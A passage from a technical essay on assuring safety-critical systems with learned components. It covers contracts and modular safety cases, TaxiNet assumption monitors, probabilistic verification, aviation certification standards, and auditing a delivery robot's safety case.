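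To combine components, engineers check that each assumption is met by another component's guarantee or by the environment. The detector's reports meet the planner's assumption, the planner limits the speed, and the camera supplies the pictures. No component can supply daylight, so daylight remains an assumption of the whole robot and belongs in the operational design domain.

This check is not enough when two components rely on each other. Suppose the robot goes too fast, the pictures blur and the detector misses a pedestrian. Neither component has broken its contract, because the detector's assumption about speed was false and the planner never received the report its contract assumed. Engineers can fix this by putting the speed limit in a separate contract that assumes nothing about the detector.

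*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives a formal rule that covers such circles. A component meets its contract if its guarantee holds in all of its behaviours that satisfy its assumptions. The combined system then needs one assumption, which is that every component's assumptions hold whenever every component meets its contract. The speeding robot violates this assumption, so the rule exposes the gap.

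A new component can replace an old one, with no change to the rest of the argument, if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. The robot's engineers might consider three new detectors:

- A detector that reports pedestrians at 6 m but needs twice as much light guarantees more and also assumes more. It could fail on a dull afternoon, so it is not a valid replacement.
- A detector that matches the old one in daylight and also works at dusk is valid.
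- A detector that takes 0.25 s guarantees less, so the rule excludes it. The robot and the pedestrian would close 4.9 m instead of 4.7 m, which is still under 5 m, so the engineers could use it if they revised the planner's contract and the stopping calculation.

The rule applies only to what is in the contract. The detector's contract sets no limit on false reports, so a detector that reported a pedestrian in every picture would be a valid replacement, even though the robot would never move.

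For larger systems, software can apply these rules. *Pacti* (2023) expresses contracts as constraints on named variables, because the standard definitions are hard to implement directly.

### Modular safety cases and bought-in components

A modular safety case divides the argument in a similar way. Each module covers one part of the system and lists public claims that other modules may use. In Goal Structuring Notation, an author cites another module's public claim with a symbol called an away goal. The supporting evidence stays in the original module, so if a detector supplier reruns its tests and the public claim is still true, nobody has to rewrite the robot's safety case.

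Someone still has to argue that the modules fit together. If the supplier claims in its module that the detector finds pedestrians at 5 m in daylight, this argument has to show that both companies mean the same thing by "pedestrian" and "daylight". It also has to rule out circular support, where each module relies on a claim from the other. The notation provides a separate contract module for this argument. Without one, an auditor could find both modules sound even though nobody is responsible for detecting children on scooters, whom the supplier left out of its tests.

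Car-part suppliers often develop a component before they know which vehicle will use it. ISO 26262 calls such a component a safety element out of context. The supplier assumes safety requirements, an integrity level and a design for the surrounding vehicle, and records these assumptions. The integrator, who puts the element into a particular vehicle, has to check each assumption. If one is false, someone has to change the element or the vehicle, or show that the difference is harmless.

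Suppose the robot's engineers buy a detector that a supplier developed for a slower robot.

| Supplier's assumption | The delivery robot | What the integrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| The robot travels at 1.5 m/s or less, so a range of 3.5 m is enough | It travels at 2.2 m/s and needs 4.7 m | Limit the robot to 1.5 m/s or buy another detector |
| The camera is 1.2 m above the ground | It is 0.6 m above the ground | Test the detector on pictures from the robot's own camera |
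| Another component stops the robot if the detector stops responding | The planner treats silence as an empty pavement | Change the planner |

A learned element also carries assumptions from its training data, and the supplier may not know all of them. The same is true of a general-purpose model that a company builds into its own product.

### The weakest assumption on a taxiing network

Boeing's experimental taxiing system steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

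TaxiNet has no formal specification that engineers could use as its guarantee. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, therefore start from the rest of the system and derive what it needs to assume about the network:

1. They divide position and heading into ranges. The smallest version has three of each, so the network can give nine different estimates.
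2. They model the controller and the aircraft's movement, and check that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is right.
3. They then let the estimates take any value, however wrong, and work backwards from the unsafe states to find the sequences of estimates that lead there.
4. They exclude those sequences. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption.

The assumption is the weakest possible because a network satisfies it if and only if the modelled aircraft stays safe with that network. To prove the whole system safe, engineers would have to show that the controller and aircraft are safe under the assumption, and that the camera and network satisfy it.

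The assumption allows some wrong estimates. When the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing further right, three of the nine estimates are safe because they make the controller turn left. One of the three is correct, one wrongly places the aircraft near the line, and one wrongly has it pointing roughly straight ahead. A developer who tested only for accuracy would count the last two as failures.

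Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. They propose using the assumption for testing and training, or as a runtime monitor that stops the aircraft when the estimates violate it. The aircraft does not know its true position in service, so the monitor uses a stricter assumption about the estimates alone. In the smallest version, this assumption has 7 states and the model of the controller and aircraft has 99. With 101 position ranges, the assumption has 301 states and the model has 92,709.

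The monitor's guarantee depends on the aircraft moving as the published model predicts. In that model, the aircraft can safely reach seven of the nine combinations of position and heading, and these correspond to the monitor's seven states. The monitor in effect calculates where the aircraft must be from its known starting point and the command that each estimate triggers. If a gust pushed the aircraft sideways, the monitor would be tracking the wrong position, and its guarantee would no longer hold.

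The monitor would also stop the aircraft often. Its probability of intervening approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, although it rises more slowly if the network is more accurate.

### Replacing the network with probabilities

A contract does not help engineers calculate how safe the system is when a component breaks it, as Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, point out. Measured error probabilities can fill this gap. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), the researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and built a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gives each estimate for each true value. This is the matrix for heading:

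| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

They replaced the camera and network with these probabilities and used a program called a probabilistic model checker to calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway within a given number of steps. The method works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs.

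TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's position correctly in 62% of the images, but it did worst near the edges of the taxiway. The aircraft was far to the left in 398 images. TaxiNet recognised this in only 101 of them and placed the aircraft on the centre line in 152.

The calculation assumes that the images are independent samples from a mix that never changes. This assumption can matter a lot for the system's retry rule. Păsăreanu and colleagues add a check on the network's internal values. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. The check passed 82% of the images, and heading accuracy on those was 76%, up from 70%.

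The published code allows ten attempts. If 17.9% of pictures fail independently, ten in a row will fail about 3 times in 100 million. But glare that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next nine. If all ten pass or fail together, the system aborts about 18% of the time.

Watson and colleagues tested the effect of lighting by splitting the images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. The researchers then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line within 40 steps, assuming it has at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight.

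| Lighting | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Chosen at random at every step | 0.307 |

The figure in the last row, 0.307, comes from a single confusion matrix for all the images. It is ten times the figure for a journey in bright light and little more than half the figure for one in the dark. An auditor who saw only 0.307 would not learn that the system works far better by day.

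Even with separate matrices, the model treats errors within a stretch of bright or dark taxiway as independent. But a skid mark that misleads the network in one frame may also mislead it in the next. *The Missing Link* addresses this problem by requiring an explicit expression that links error rates in single frames to the probability of a harmful sequence. The expression can differ between conditions because rain, for instance, may cause the same error in several consecutive frames.

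Watson and colleagues also combine stretches of a journey in a way that resembles contracts. Suppose that if the aircraft starts any stretch with an acceptable spread of positions and headings, the probability of an error on that stretch is at most ε, and that if it avoids an error, it also ends with an acceptable spread. Then the probability of an error over k stretches, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. If ε is 0.01, the bound for 20 stretches is about 18%.

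### When the inputs differ from the test data

The main objection to contracts for learned components is that the guarantee holds only for a particular distribution of inputs, which the contract cannot fully describe. The robot's detector may miss one pedestrian in 10,000 "in daylight", but daylight includes low sun, glare from snow and winter days when many people wear black coats. Engineers can add these conditions to the contract, but they cannot list every condition that affects the model.

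Some researchers use data to find the conditions under which a component meets its contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes perception contracts, which give a set of permitted outputs for each true state of the system. The real component's outputs must all fall within that set, but only in some of the possible environments. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) use test data and the safety requirement to narrow down those environments for an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates. Their method can also identify conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

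Even in a familiar environment, engineers can only estimate the error rates. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each estimate with a range. For a car that brakes when it detects an obstacle, the paper divides the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculates a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. It then widens the interval, because the rate also changes within a bin. In the paper's simulated example, the detector finds 62% of obstacles at 30 m but only 38% at 40 m, so an average for that bin would be too high at 40 m. Without the widening, the calculated safety range contained the measured value only when the bins were very small.

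The usual reply to the objection is to check the assumptions against data from the place of use. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) first calculate ranges of error rates in one environment and find the lowest probability of safe operation that those ranges allow. They then collect data in a new environment and calculate the probability that the new error rates fall within the old ranges. They can then state, for example, that they are 90% confident that the system is safe on at least 99% of journeys. This confidence falls as the new environment becomes less like the old one.

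An auditor should ask how Peper and colleagues arrive at that single confidence figure. The method gives a separate figure for each state of the system, but the safety result needs every state to be within its range. The lowest figure, which they describe as a conservative choice, can overstate the probability of this. If each of 100 states independently has a 0.99 probability of being within range, the lowest figure is 0.99, but the probability that all of them are within range is about 0.37. In practice they use the median, which can stay high even if nearly half the states are out of range.

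Engineers can also monitor some assumptions in service. The robot can measure light and blur in its pictures, and slow down when either leaves the range the developers tested. It cannot easily detect that more people are wearing black, and it keeps no record of the pedestrians it misses.

### What an update puts in doubt

Suppose an engineer changes how long the planner waits before it brakes. The trace links lead from the edited code to the planner's tests and the stopping calculation. A traceability tool can mark these links as suspect, which means someone has to confirm they still hold. A code edit can have wider effects, such as overloading the processor, but most of the planner's behaviour will stay the same.

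Retraining the detector adjusts values throughout the model, so its behaviour may change on any picture, including pictures unlike the new training data.

| Evidence | After the edit to the planner | After retraining the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the detector | Still valid | Suspect |
| Tests of the planner | Suspect where the wait affects them | Valid if the detector still meets its contract |
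| Stopping calculation | Suspect | Valid if the detector still reports at 5 m within 0.2 s |
| Tests of the detector and laser scanner together | Still valid | Suspect |
| Tests of the brakes | Still valid | Still valid |

Contracts therefore limit how much the engineers have to redo, but they first have to show that the new detector meets its contract. A better average score does not show this, because it can hide a regression, which is a case where the new version does worse than the old one. Suppose the developers test both versions on the same 10,000 people:

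| People in the test | Number | Missed by the old model | Missed by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 9,500 | 190 | 76 |
| In wheelchairs | 500 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 195 | 116 |

The new model's overall recall in detecting people is 98.8%, up from 98.1%, but it misses 8% of wheelchair users, up from 1%. Developers can find this regression by comparing groups only if they thought to label wheelchairs. To find regressions in groups they didn't label, they can list every person the old model detected and the new one missed, and look for what those people have in common.

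An update can make the whole robot less safe even if the detector improves. The old detector misses 100 pedestrians in a million, and the scanner misses one in 20 of those, so the robot misses 5. Suppose the new detector misses only 50, but most of them are wearing black coats, which the scanner also detects poorly. If the scanner misses one in five of those 50, the robot now misses 10 in a million, which is twice its budget. The replacement rule would still accept the new version, because the detector's contract limits how many people it misses but not which people.

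Frequent updates also leave too little time to collect evidence. To show that a detector misses at most 5 pedestrians in a million, the engineers need it to detect about 600,000 in a row. A fleet of 100 robots that each stop for someone ten times a day would take 600 days to encounter that many people. If the developers retrain the model every month, no version will be in service for long enough.

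### Keeping the safety case current

The safety case can also become outdated even if nobody changes the robot. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, in which engineers connect claims and assumptions to data from operation and review the argument when the data no longer support it. For example, the robot's risk budget is based on it having to stop for someone once an hour. If its logs record three such stops an hour, it can fail to stop on only about 2.7 in a million occasions, instead of 8, and every component's share has to shrink.

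Operational data has gaps, however. If the detector misses someone who then steps aside, the robot records an uneventful journey. The engineers would have to look for such cases in stored video or scanner records.

When developers change the system, the change process needs its own argument. Bloomfield and colleagues provide a template whose main claims are that the agreed changes are adequate, that the developers will implement and deploy them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate.

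Regulators have to decide whether to review every update. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes in advance. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. For devices that use AI, FDA guidance divides the plan into three parts:

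- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including how the manufacturer will manage data and retrain the model
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

A similar plan for the robot might let the developers retrain the detector on new pictures from the same town, but not extend its use to night-time. It would also have to state which test results are good enough for release, and that is difficult for small groups.

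Suppose the old model misses 1% of wheelchair users, and the plan requires each new version to miss no more than 5 in a fresh sample of 500. An equally good model would fail this test 38% of the time by chance. If the plan set the same kind of limit for ten groups, an equally good model would pass all ten tests less than 1% of the time. The developers could relax the limit to 10 misses, which an equally good model would meet 99% of the time. But a model that missed wheelchair users twice as often would then pass 58% of the time. The regulator has to weigh both kinds of error when it reviews the plan, because it will not review each update.

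## What can be inspected inside a learned component

The delivery robot's planner must keep braking until the wheels stop, and an auditor can read the code that makes it do so on every journey, tested or not. The detector is a neural network and has no such code. Its behaviour depends on millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and it uses nearly all of them to process every picture, so nobody can identify the weights that make it report a child on a scooter.

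### The missing link from requirement to weights

Bloomfield and colleagues treat this gap in traceability as a defeater, a reason to doubt the safety argument. Engineers can trace a learned component's functional requirements to its training data, learning parameters and test cases, but typically not to the parts of the model that address a particular requirement. They can therefore show that the component handles individual examples, but not that it meets the requirement in every case.

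The same report compares training data to a design model from which a tool generates code automatically. A code generator follows fixed rules, so an engineer can usually find the code that came from each block of the design. Weights are harder to trace to a particular picture of a wheelchair, because every training picture changes weights throughout the network.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, summarises a problem the two bodies described in a joint statement of concerns in 2021. In conventional engineering, people design software for other people to read, and they can trace the source code to functional requirements. In machine learning, a machine produces the low-level design from data, and people cannot directly understand that design or trace it to the function's requirements.

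Auditors also cannot trace from parts of the network back to the requirements. If the detector has learned to ignore anyone standing beside a bus-stop advertisement, no separate part of the network contains that behavior, so auditors cannot find it and check which requirement it serves. Structural coverage does not reveal it either.

Darren Cofer, an engineer at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, argues in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that traceability objectives are irrelevant to machine learning, because neither the weights nor individual lines of code represent design choices traceable to a requirement. He asks instead how developers can show that training introduced no unintended behaviour.

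### What developers can trace instead

Provenance is a record of how a particular version of a model was made, from the raw data through labelling and training to the file on the vehicle. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to document the whole process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the record helps engineers find the cause of an anomaly and confirms that the delivered model came from a known dataset and training set-up. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) propose tracing requirements, data, software, the training process and test results together, because the weights matter at least as much as the code that processes them.

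If the robot started missing wheelchair users after an update, good provenance records might let an auditor trace the failure to a script that deleted every picture from the hospital's street before the developers trained the new version. But an intact record for the previous version would show only that its training set included the wheelchair pictures. The auditor would still need test results to know what the model had learned from them.

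When training is reproducible, an auditor can check the training record by rerunning the training with the recorded data and settings and comparing the result with the delivered model. If the two are identical, the record is complete enough to recreate the model, and nobody altered the weights after training. The rerun also reproduces any faults in the model, so a match does not show that the model is free of them.

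An exact match can be hard to obtain. Computers round decimal fractions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and to 0.6 if it adds the last two first. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and over many training steps these tiny differences can produce different models.

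Training reruns can be informative even when they don't reproduce exactly the same detector. Suppose five reruns each reach a recall of 0.98 but disagree about 300 of the 20,000 test pictures. The training data did not determine what the detector should do with those 300. If most of them show wheelchair users, the dataset requirement for wheelchairs is probably too weak.

Engineers can also stop tracing a requirement at the component's boundary. An auditor can then conclude that engineers have assigned the requirement to this component, and can look for tests at that boundary. A learned component usually includes ordinary code around the network, so where engineers draw the boundary affects how much an auditor can inspect. For example, code in the robot's detector might discard any box less than 120 pixels tall, to avoid false alarms from distant objects. If a child 1 m tall is only 100 pixels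 tall in the image at 5 m, an auditor who reads that code can see that the detector will never report such a child at that distance. Treating the whole detector as an opaque unit would hide this fault.

Tests of the trained model apply to the robot only if the deployed model behaves in the same way. Developers train on powerful computers, often with 32 bits for each weight, and may then store each weight in 8 bits so that the model fits a small onboard processor. EASA requires them to document such changes and show that they do not degrade the model's behaviour. Comparing average results is not enough because, as with a retrained model, the averages can match even if the deployed model has new misses in one group, such as children.

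The comparison needs no labels, so developers can run both versions on every picture the robots have stored and look for disagreements. This is far cheaper than labelling 600,000 pedestrians. Even where the two versions agree, both may be wrong.

### Explanations of outputs and analysis of the network

An explanation of an output describes why the model gave it. For a vision model this may be a heatmap, which marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. EASA distinguishes explanations for developers and auditors, who must justify the model's behaviour, from explanations for pilots and other users, who must decide whether to act on its advice.

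Heatmaps are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the heatmaps for correctly detected pedestrians mostly highlight their legs, the auditor has reason to suspect that the detector will miss people in wheelchairs, and the developers can test that directly. If the heatmaps cover the whole body, the auditor has learned something about how the detector handled those pictures but little about how it will handle others. A heatmap also simplifies what the network computes, so a sensible-looking one may leave out something that influenced the answer.

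Other methods search the network for parts that correspond to concepts an engineer would recognise, such as "person" or "wheel". If these methods succeeded completely, an auditor could have an "implemented by" link to part of the detector. The developers would have to show that this part responds to pedestrians, that switching it off stops the detector from reporting them, and that no pedestrian reports are produced by another route through the network.

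Cofer lists a method that produces something close to a readable rule. In many networks, each neuron is either active or inactive for a given input. Software can search for a pattern of active and inactive neurons that guarantees a certain output, and a solver can sometimes prove that it does. For the robot, the rule might be that the detector reports a pedestrian whenever 40 particular neurons are active.

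The requirement, however, is that the detector reports a pedestrian whenever one is within 5 m. To prove this from the rule, the developers would also have to prove that every pedestrian within 5 m activates those 40 neurons. They cannot, because nobody can specify which of all possible pictures contain a pedestrian, so they can only measure how often the neurons activate on labelled pictures. If 9,600 of 10,000 labelled pedestrians activate them, the proof of the rule accounts for the reports on those 9,600. For the other 400, the developers have only the test results, and for pedestrians outside the sample they have an estimate of how often the neurons activate.

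The link therefore fails at the definition of "pedestrian", and better methods for reading networks would not by themselves repair it. Developers could still use the pattern to look for what the 400 have in common, or to slow the robot when the pattern is absent. The check on the internal values of TaxiNet, the taxiing network, worked in a similar way. Retraining may also rearrange the network, so developers would have to find and prove the pattern again for each version, whereas unchanged lines of a planner's code usually keep their links.

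Developers can instead split the network into modules before they train it. One module might outline each person, and another might use the outline to estimate how far away the person is. Each module then has its own requirement, labels and tests, so a trace link can lead to a single module rather than to the whole detector. The weights inside each module are as hard to trace as before.

Such a link is sound only if the output passed between the modules means what its name suggests. If the developers train both networks together to reduce the final error, the first may draw slightly wider outlines for people in shade, and the second may come to depend on the extra width. An auditor could check this by feeding hand-drawn outlines to the second network. If its distance estimates get much worse, it has been relying on something other than the shape of the person.

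Developers can link a requirement to a module boundary that they have designed and tested in this way. A pattern that they find after training supports a narrower claim about what the network does once the pattern appears.

### Learning assurance and the draft aviation standard

EASA's response to the missing link is learning assurance, the planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise well enough and be sufficiently robust. Evidence about data, training and results replaces some of the evidence that engineers would have obtained by reading code.

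The work follows a W-shaped process. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from system requirements to detailed design and then up through testing. The W in the draft aviation standard consists of two Vs. The first covers defining, training, validating and verifying the model, and the second covers implementing the trained model in software and hardware and integrating it into the system. Developers therefore verify the model once after training and again after installing it on the target equipment.

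One of EASA's objectives asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on the data used to train it. A basic bound from statistical learning theory shows why this is hard for large networks. If the examples are independent, then with 95% confidence

gap in error rate ≤ √((b ln 2 + ln 20) ÷ 2n)

Here b is the number of bits needed to store the weights and n is the number of training examples. A network with a million 8-bit weights has b = 8 million. With 20,000 pictures, the formula gives a gap of nearly 12, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A network with 500 8-bit weights would need about 14 million examples for a gap of one percentage point. Getting that many is feasible if a computer can generate the examples and their correct answers.

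Tighter bounds exist, and developers can avoid the problem by testing on fresh data. With 20,000 independent pictures not used in training or model selection, b drops out of the formula, and the true error rate is at most 0.9 percentage points above the measured one, however large the network is. That bound is still far too loose for rare failures, since the robot's detector is allowed to miss only 0.0005% of pedestrians.

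EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes MLEAP, a two-year project that looked for practical ways to meet the learning-assurance objectives. The project investigated how to show that data is representative, that a model generalises, and that models and learning algorithms are robust. Tracing requirements to weights was not a main focus.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a common standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. Its central concept is the machine learning constituent, which contains one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers treat the constituent as a single entity for assurance. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the constituent sits between the system and its items of hardware and software. Engineers pass requirements down from the system to the constituent, the new standard governs the learning inside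 it, and existing standards still apply to the software and hardware that implement it.

The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled data before deployment and do not change afterwards. It will also go no higher than Design Assurance Level C, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. EASA sets the same limits for the applications it will initially accept, and says it excludes Levels A and B because of limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. EASA does not lower a learned component's level just because it is a small part of a larger system.

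Publication has been delayed. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committees were then aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The accompanying document on use cases has a target date of 30 June 2027, so the first developers to use the standard may not have worked examples.

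The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process rather than on the deployed model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants applicants to write requirements for characteristics such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of its data, and then to show that the deployed system meets those requirements. This would prevent a developer from substituting a well-documented process for a good result.

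### The Collins cruise-level adviser

EASA began with general guidance, while the FAA chose to learn from individual applications. One of the first applications came from Collins Aerospace, whose Recommended Cruise Level function suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. The function uses a small neural network instead of an algorithm that needs much more computation.

Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a low-stakes application, which let them work out what evidence a neural network needs without exposing flights to high risk. They classified the function at Level D because it only advises a pilot, who decides what to do. Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*, quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying that "the goal was to test the certification path itself". The work with the FAA took more than a year.

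Collins opened the process with a white paper that covered:

- the network's architecture, its intended use and the conditions in which it would operate
- the training data, how the company collected and curated it, and the training procedure, including tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy, reliability and the function's other criteria.

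Collins and the FAA then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, a document that settles a new certification question. The agreement covers only how to show compliance, so Collins still has to produce the evidence for each product. Being only one part of the software did not exempt the network from the usual assurance requirements.

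Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans describes how Collins traced the function's requirements. The low assurance level probably let Collins skip the hardest part of the tracing, since DO-178C does not require developers to trace low-level requirements or source code at Level D. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) also concludes that a machine-learning workflow can satisfy the standard's Level D objectives, despite major incompatibilities with traditional software development. The Collins agreement is therefore a precedent for accepting a neural network whose weights nobody can trace to requirements, but only where the rules do not require that tracing.

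The application was also easy because the network stands in for an existing algorithm, so developers can presumably calculate the right answer for any input and generate as many test cases as they like. The robot's developers have no such algorithm for determining whether a picture contains a pedestrian.

An auditor should still examine the classification, because it depends on a pilot noticing bad advice. Boeing's assessment of MCAS also relied on pilots to respond correctly. Pilots have far more time to consider a suggested cruise level than to respond to MCAS, but someone should check that they could recognise one that is too high for the aircraft's weight.

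### Whether evidence at the boundary can replace an internal link

The case for internal traceability is that tests at a component's boundary come from requirements, so they tend to miss behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. The usual ways of finding such behaviour in code do not work on a neural network, and for the most critical functions nobody can run enough tests to compensate.

The opposing case is that engineers wanted links only as a way to know that the software does what it should and nothing else. If they can establish that directly, they don't need to know which weights are responsible. Ford takes this view when he says that Collins verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice". Links to code can also miss faults. Mars Polar Lander's programmers could trace every software requirement to a legitimate parent requirement, but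 the software probably still shut off the engines too early.

For small networks, engineers can sometimes obtain the direct evidence. In a talk hosted by the software company MathWorks, Collins describes dividing the whole range of possible inputs into regions and using a solver to prove that the network's error stays below a limit everywhere in each region. If a network has four inputs and the engineers divide each into 50 ranges, there are 6.25 million regions, and a solver that takes a tenth of a second for each would finish in about a week. With a fifth input it would need about a year, so the method is impractical for camera pictures, which have millions of inputs.

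Such analysis can also find behaviour that nobody intended. Cofer describes analysing a Boeing neural network for avoiding collisions with two colleagues. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. They also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance they considered. The solver used the network's weights to reach both results, but nobody had to decide which weights implemented which requirement.

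Cofer argues that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could qualify even for Level A if developers complete the full learning-assurance process and justify the absence of unintended behaviour. He excludes image inputs and accepts that complex networks cannot yet meet these conditions. He works for a company that wants to certify such products, but the conditions he sets are demanding.

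Neither position fully solves the problem for the robot's detector. Its developers cannot prove or test how it behaves on every possible picture, and linking a requirement to part of the network would still depend on a sample of pedestrians. They need a monitor, a lower speed or some other measure that limits the harm when the detector is wrong.

This comparison also suggests a weakness in the draft standard, which sets its limits by assurance level and not by network size. The limits exclude a five-input Level A network whose behaviour engineers might be able to prove completely, but not a camera-based Level C network, for which nobody can do so. Research on critical uses continues outside those limits. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), which GE researchers helped to write, sets out an assurance argument for a Level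 A system with black-box components and calls for further work.

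## How auditors check a decomposition, and under what rules

An auditor who cannot trace a requirement to a network's weights can still check the hazards, the division of requirements among components, the risk budgets, the data and the tests. A large safety case may contain thousands of trace links, so the auditor has to decide which ones to check.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such an audit needs: a specific claim, a scope that states which system or components it covers, criteria for judging the claim, and evidence. Test results are one kind of evidence, and the auditor has to judge whether all the evidence together is enough.

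### An audit of the delivery robot, step by step

The auditor first records exactly what the audit covers: the robot's hardware, the file of weights, the code around the network, the camera settings and the town. Without this step, the results in the safety case may come from an earlier version of the detector. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) describes a similar check for aircraft software, called a conformity inspection. Inspectors confirm that technicians took the right file from the controlled library, followed the approved loading instructions and installed the right version. They also compare the test set-up with the approved plan.

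The scope also has to state which copies of the system the conclusion covers. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) describes a hospital triage system that its supplier has licensed to twelve institutions. The supplier retrains the system overnight for about a month, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment, but Ferrario argues that the Act contains no test for whether two copies in use at the same time count as the same system. The robot's auditor can avoid that dispute by listing the file versions and towns that the conclusion covers.

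Next, the auditor lists the robot's hazards before reading the developers' list, because people who read someone else's list first tend to think of similar hazards. Comparing the lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both have missed. Suppose the developers list 40 hazards, the auditor lists 20, and 16 appear on both. The developers found 80% of the auditor's hazards. If the two lists are independent, the developers' 40 are also about 80% of all the hazards, which makes about 50 in total. The lists contain 44 different hazards between them, so about 6 are on neither. This is probably an underestimate, since two analysts tend to overlook the same obscure hazards, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

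The auditor then traces selected requirements down to the raw test results. For example, suppose the brakes must slow the robot by 2 m/s every second on dry and wet paving, and the report describes 200 successful stops. The test track's log might contain 212 stops, including 12 that an engineer excluded because of "sensor faults". If all 12 were on wet paving, the auditor has a reason to doubt the brakes, and the report doesn't mention it.

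Working upwards, the auditor picks functions and tests and asks which requirement each one serves. The auditor might find that the detector failed a test in fog and that the test isn't linked to any requirement. The developers may have removed fog from the operational design domain after the failure. That can be legitimate, but the robot then needs a way to recognise fog and stop working.

Recomputing the risk budget can reveal errors that no test would. The robot may fail to stop on at most 8 in a million occasions, and the brakes' share of that is 1 in a million. If the supplier's figure of 1 in a million applies to each wheel, and the robot needs all four brakes to stop in time, the brakes could account for up to 4 in a million, raising the total from 8 to 11.

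The auditor also challenges the assumptions, including the assumption that evidence from one system applies to another. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that the new subsystem in the 737 MAX had performed well on a military tanker, the KC-46, and that this was sufficient evidence. The system on the MAX had key differences. An auditor can respond to this kind of argument by asking for a list of every difference between the two systems and the reason each is harmless.

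Finally, the auditor records each problem, the evidence for it and what would resolve it. Before closing a finding, the auditor checks the correction and looks for the same mistake elsewhere. For example, if the brake engineers excluded inconvenient results, the auditor should also check the laser scanner's raw logs.

### How many links to check

The FAA assesses software processes and data mainly by sampling. A reviewer may, for example, follow a system requirement through the software requirements, design and code to the test results.

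If 5% of the links in a safety case are bad, the chance that n randomly chosen links are all good is about 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 59, so a random sample of 59 links has a 95% chance of including at least one bad link. An auditor who finds none can reasonably conclude that fewer than 5% are bad, but in a safety case with 2,000 links, almost 100 could still be bad.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every bad link. An auditor who recognises only half of them needs to check 119.

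Random sampling is much worse at finding a single fatal error. If just one of the 2,000 links is bad, a sample of 59 has a 3% chance of including it (59 ÷ 2,000). To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would have to check 1,900 links.

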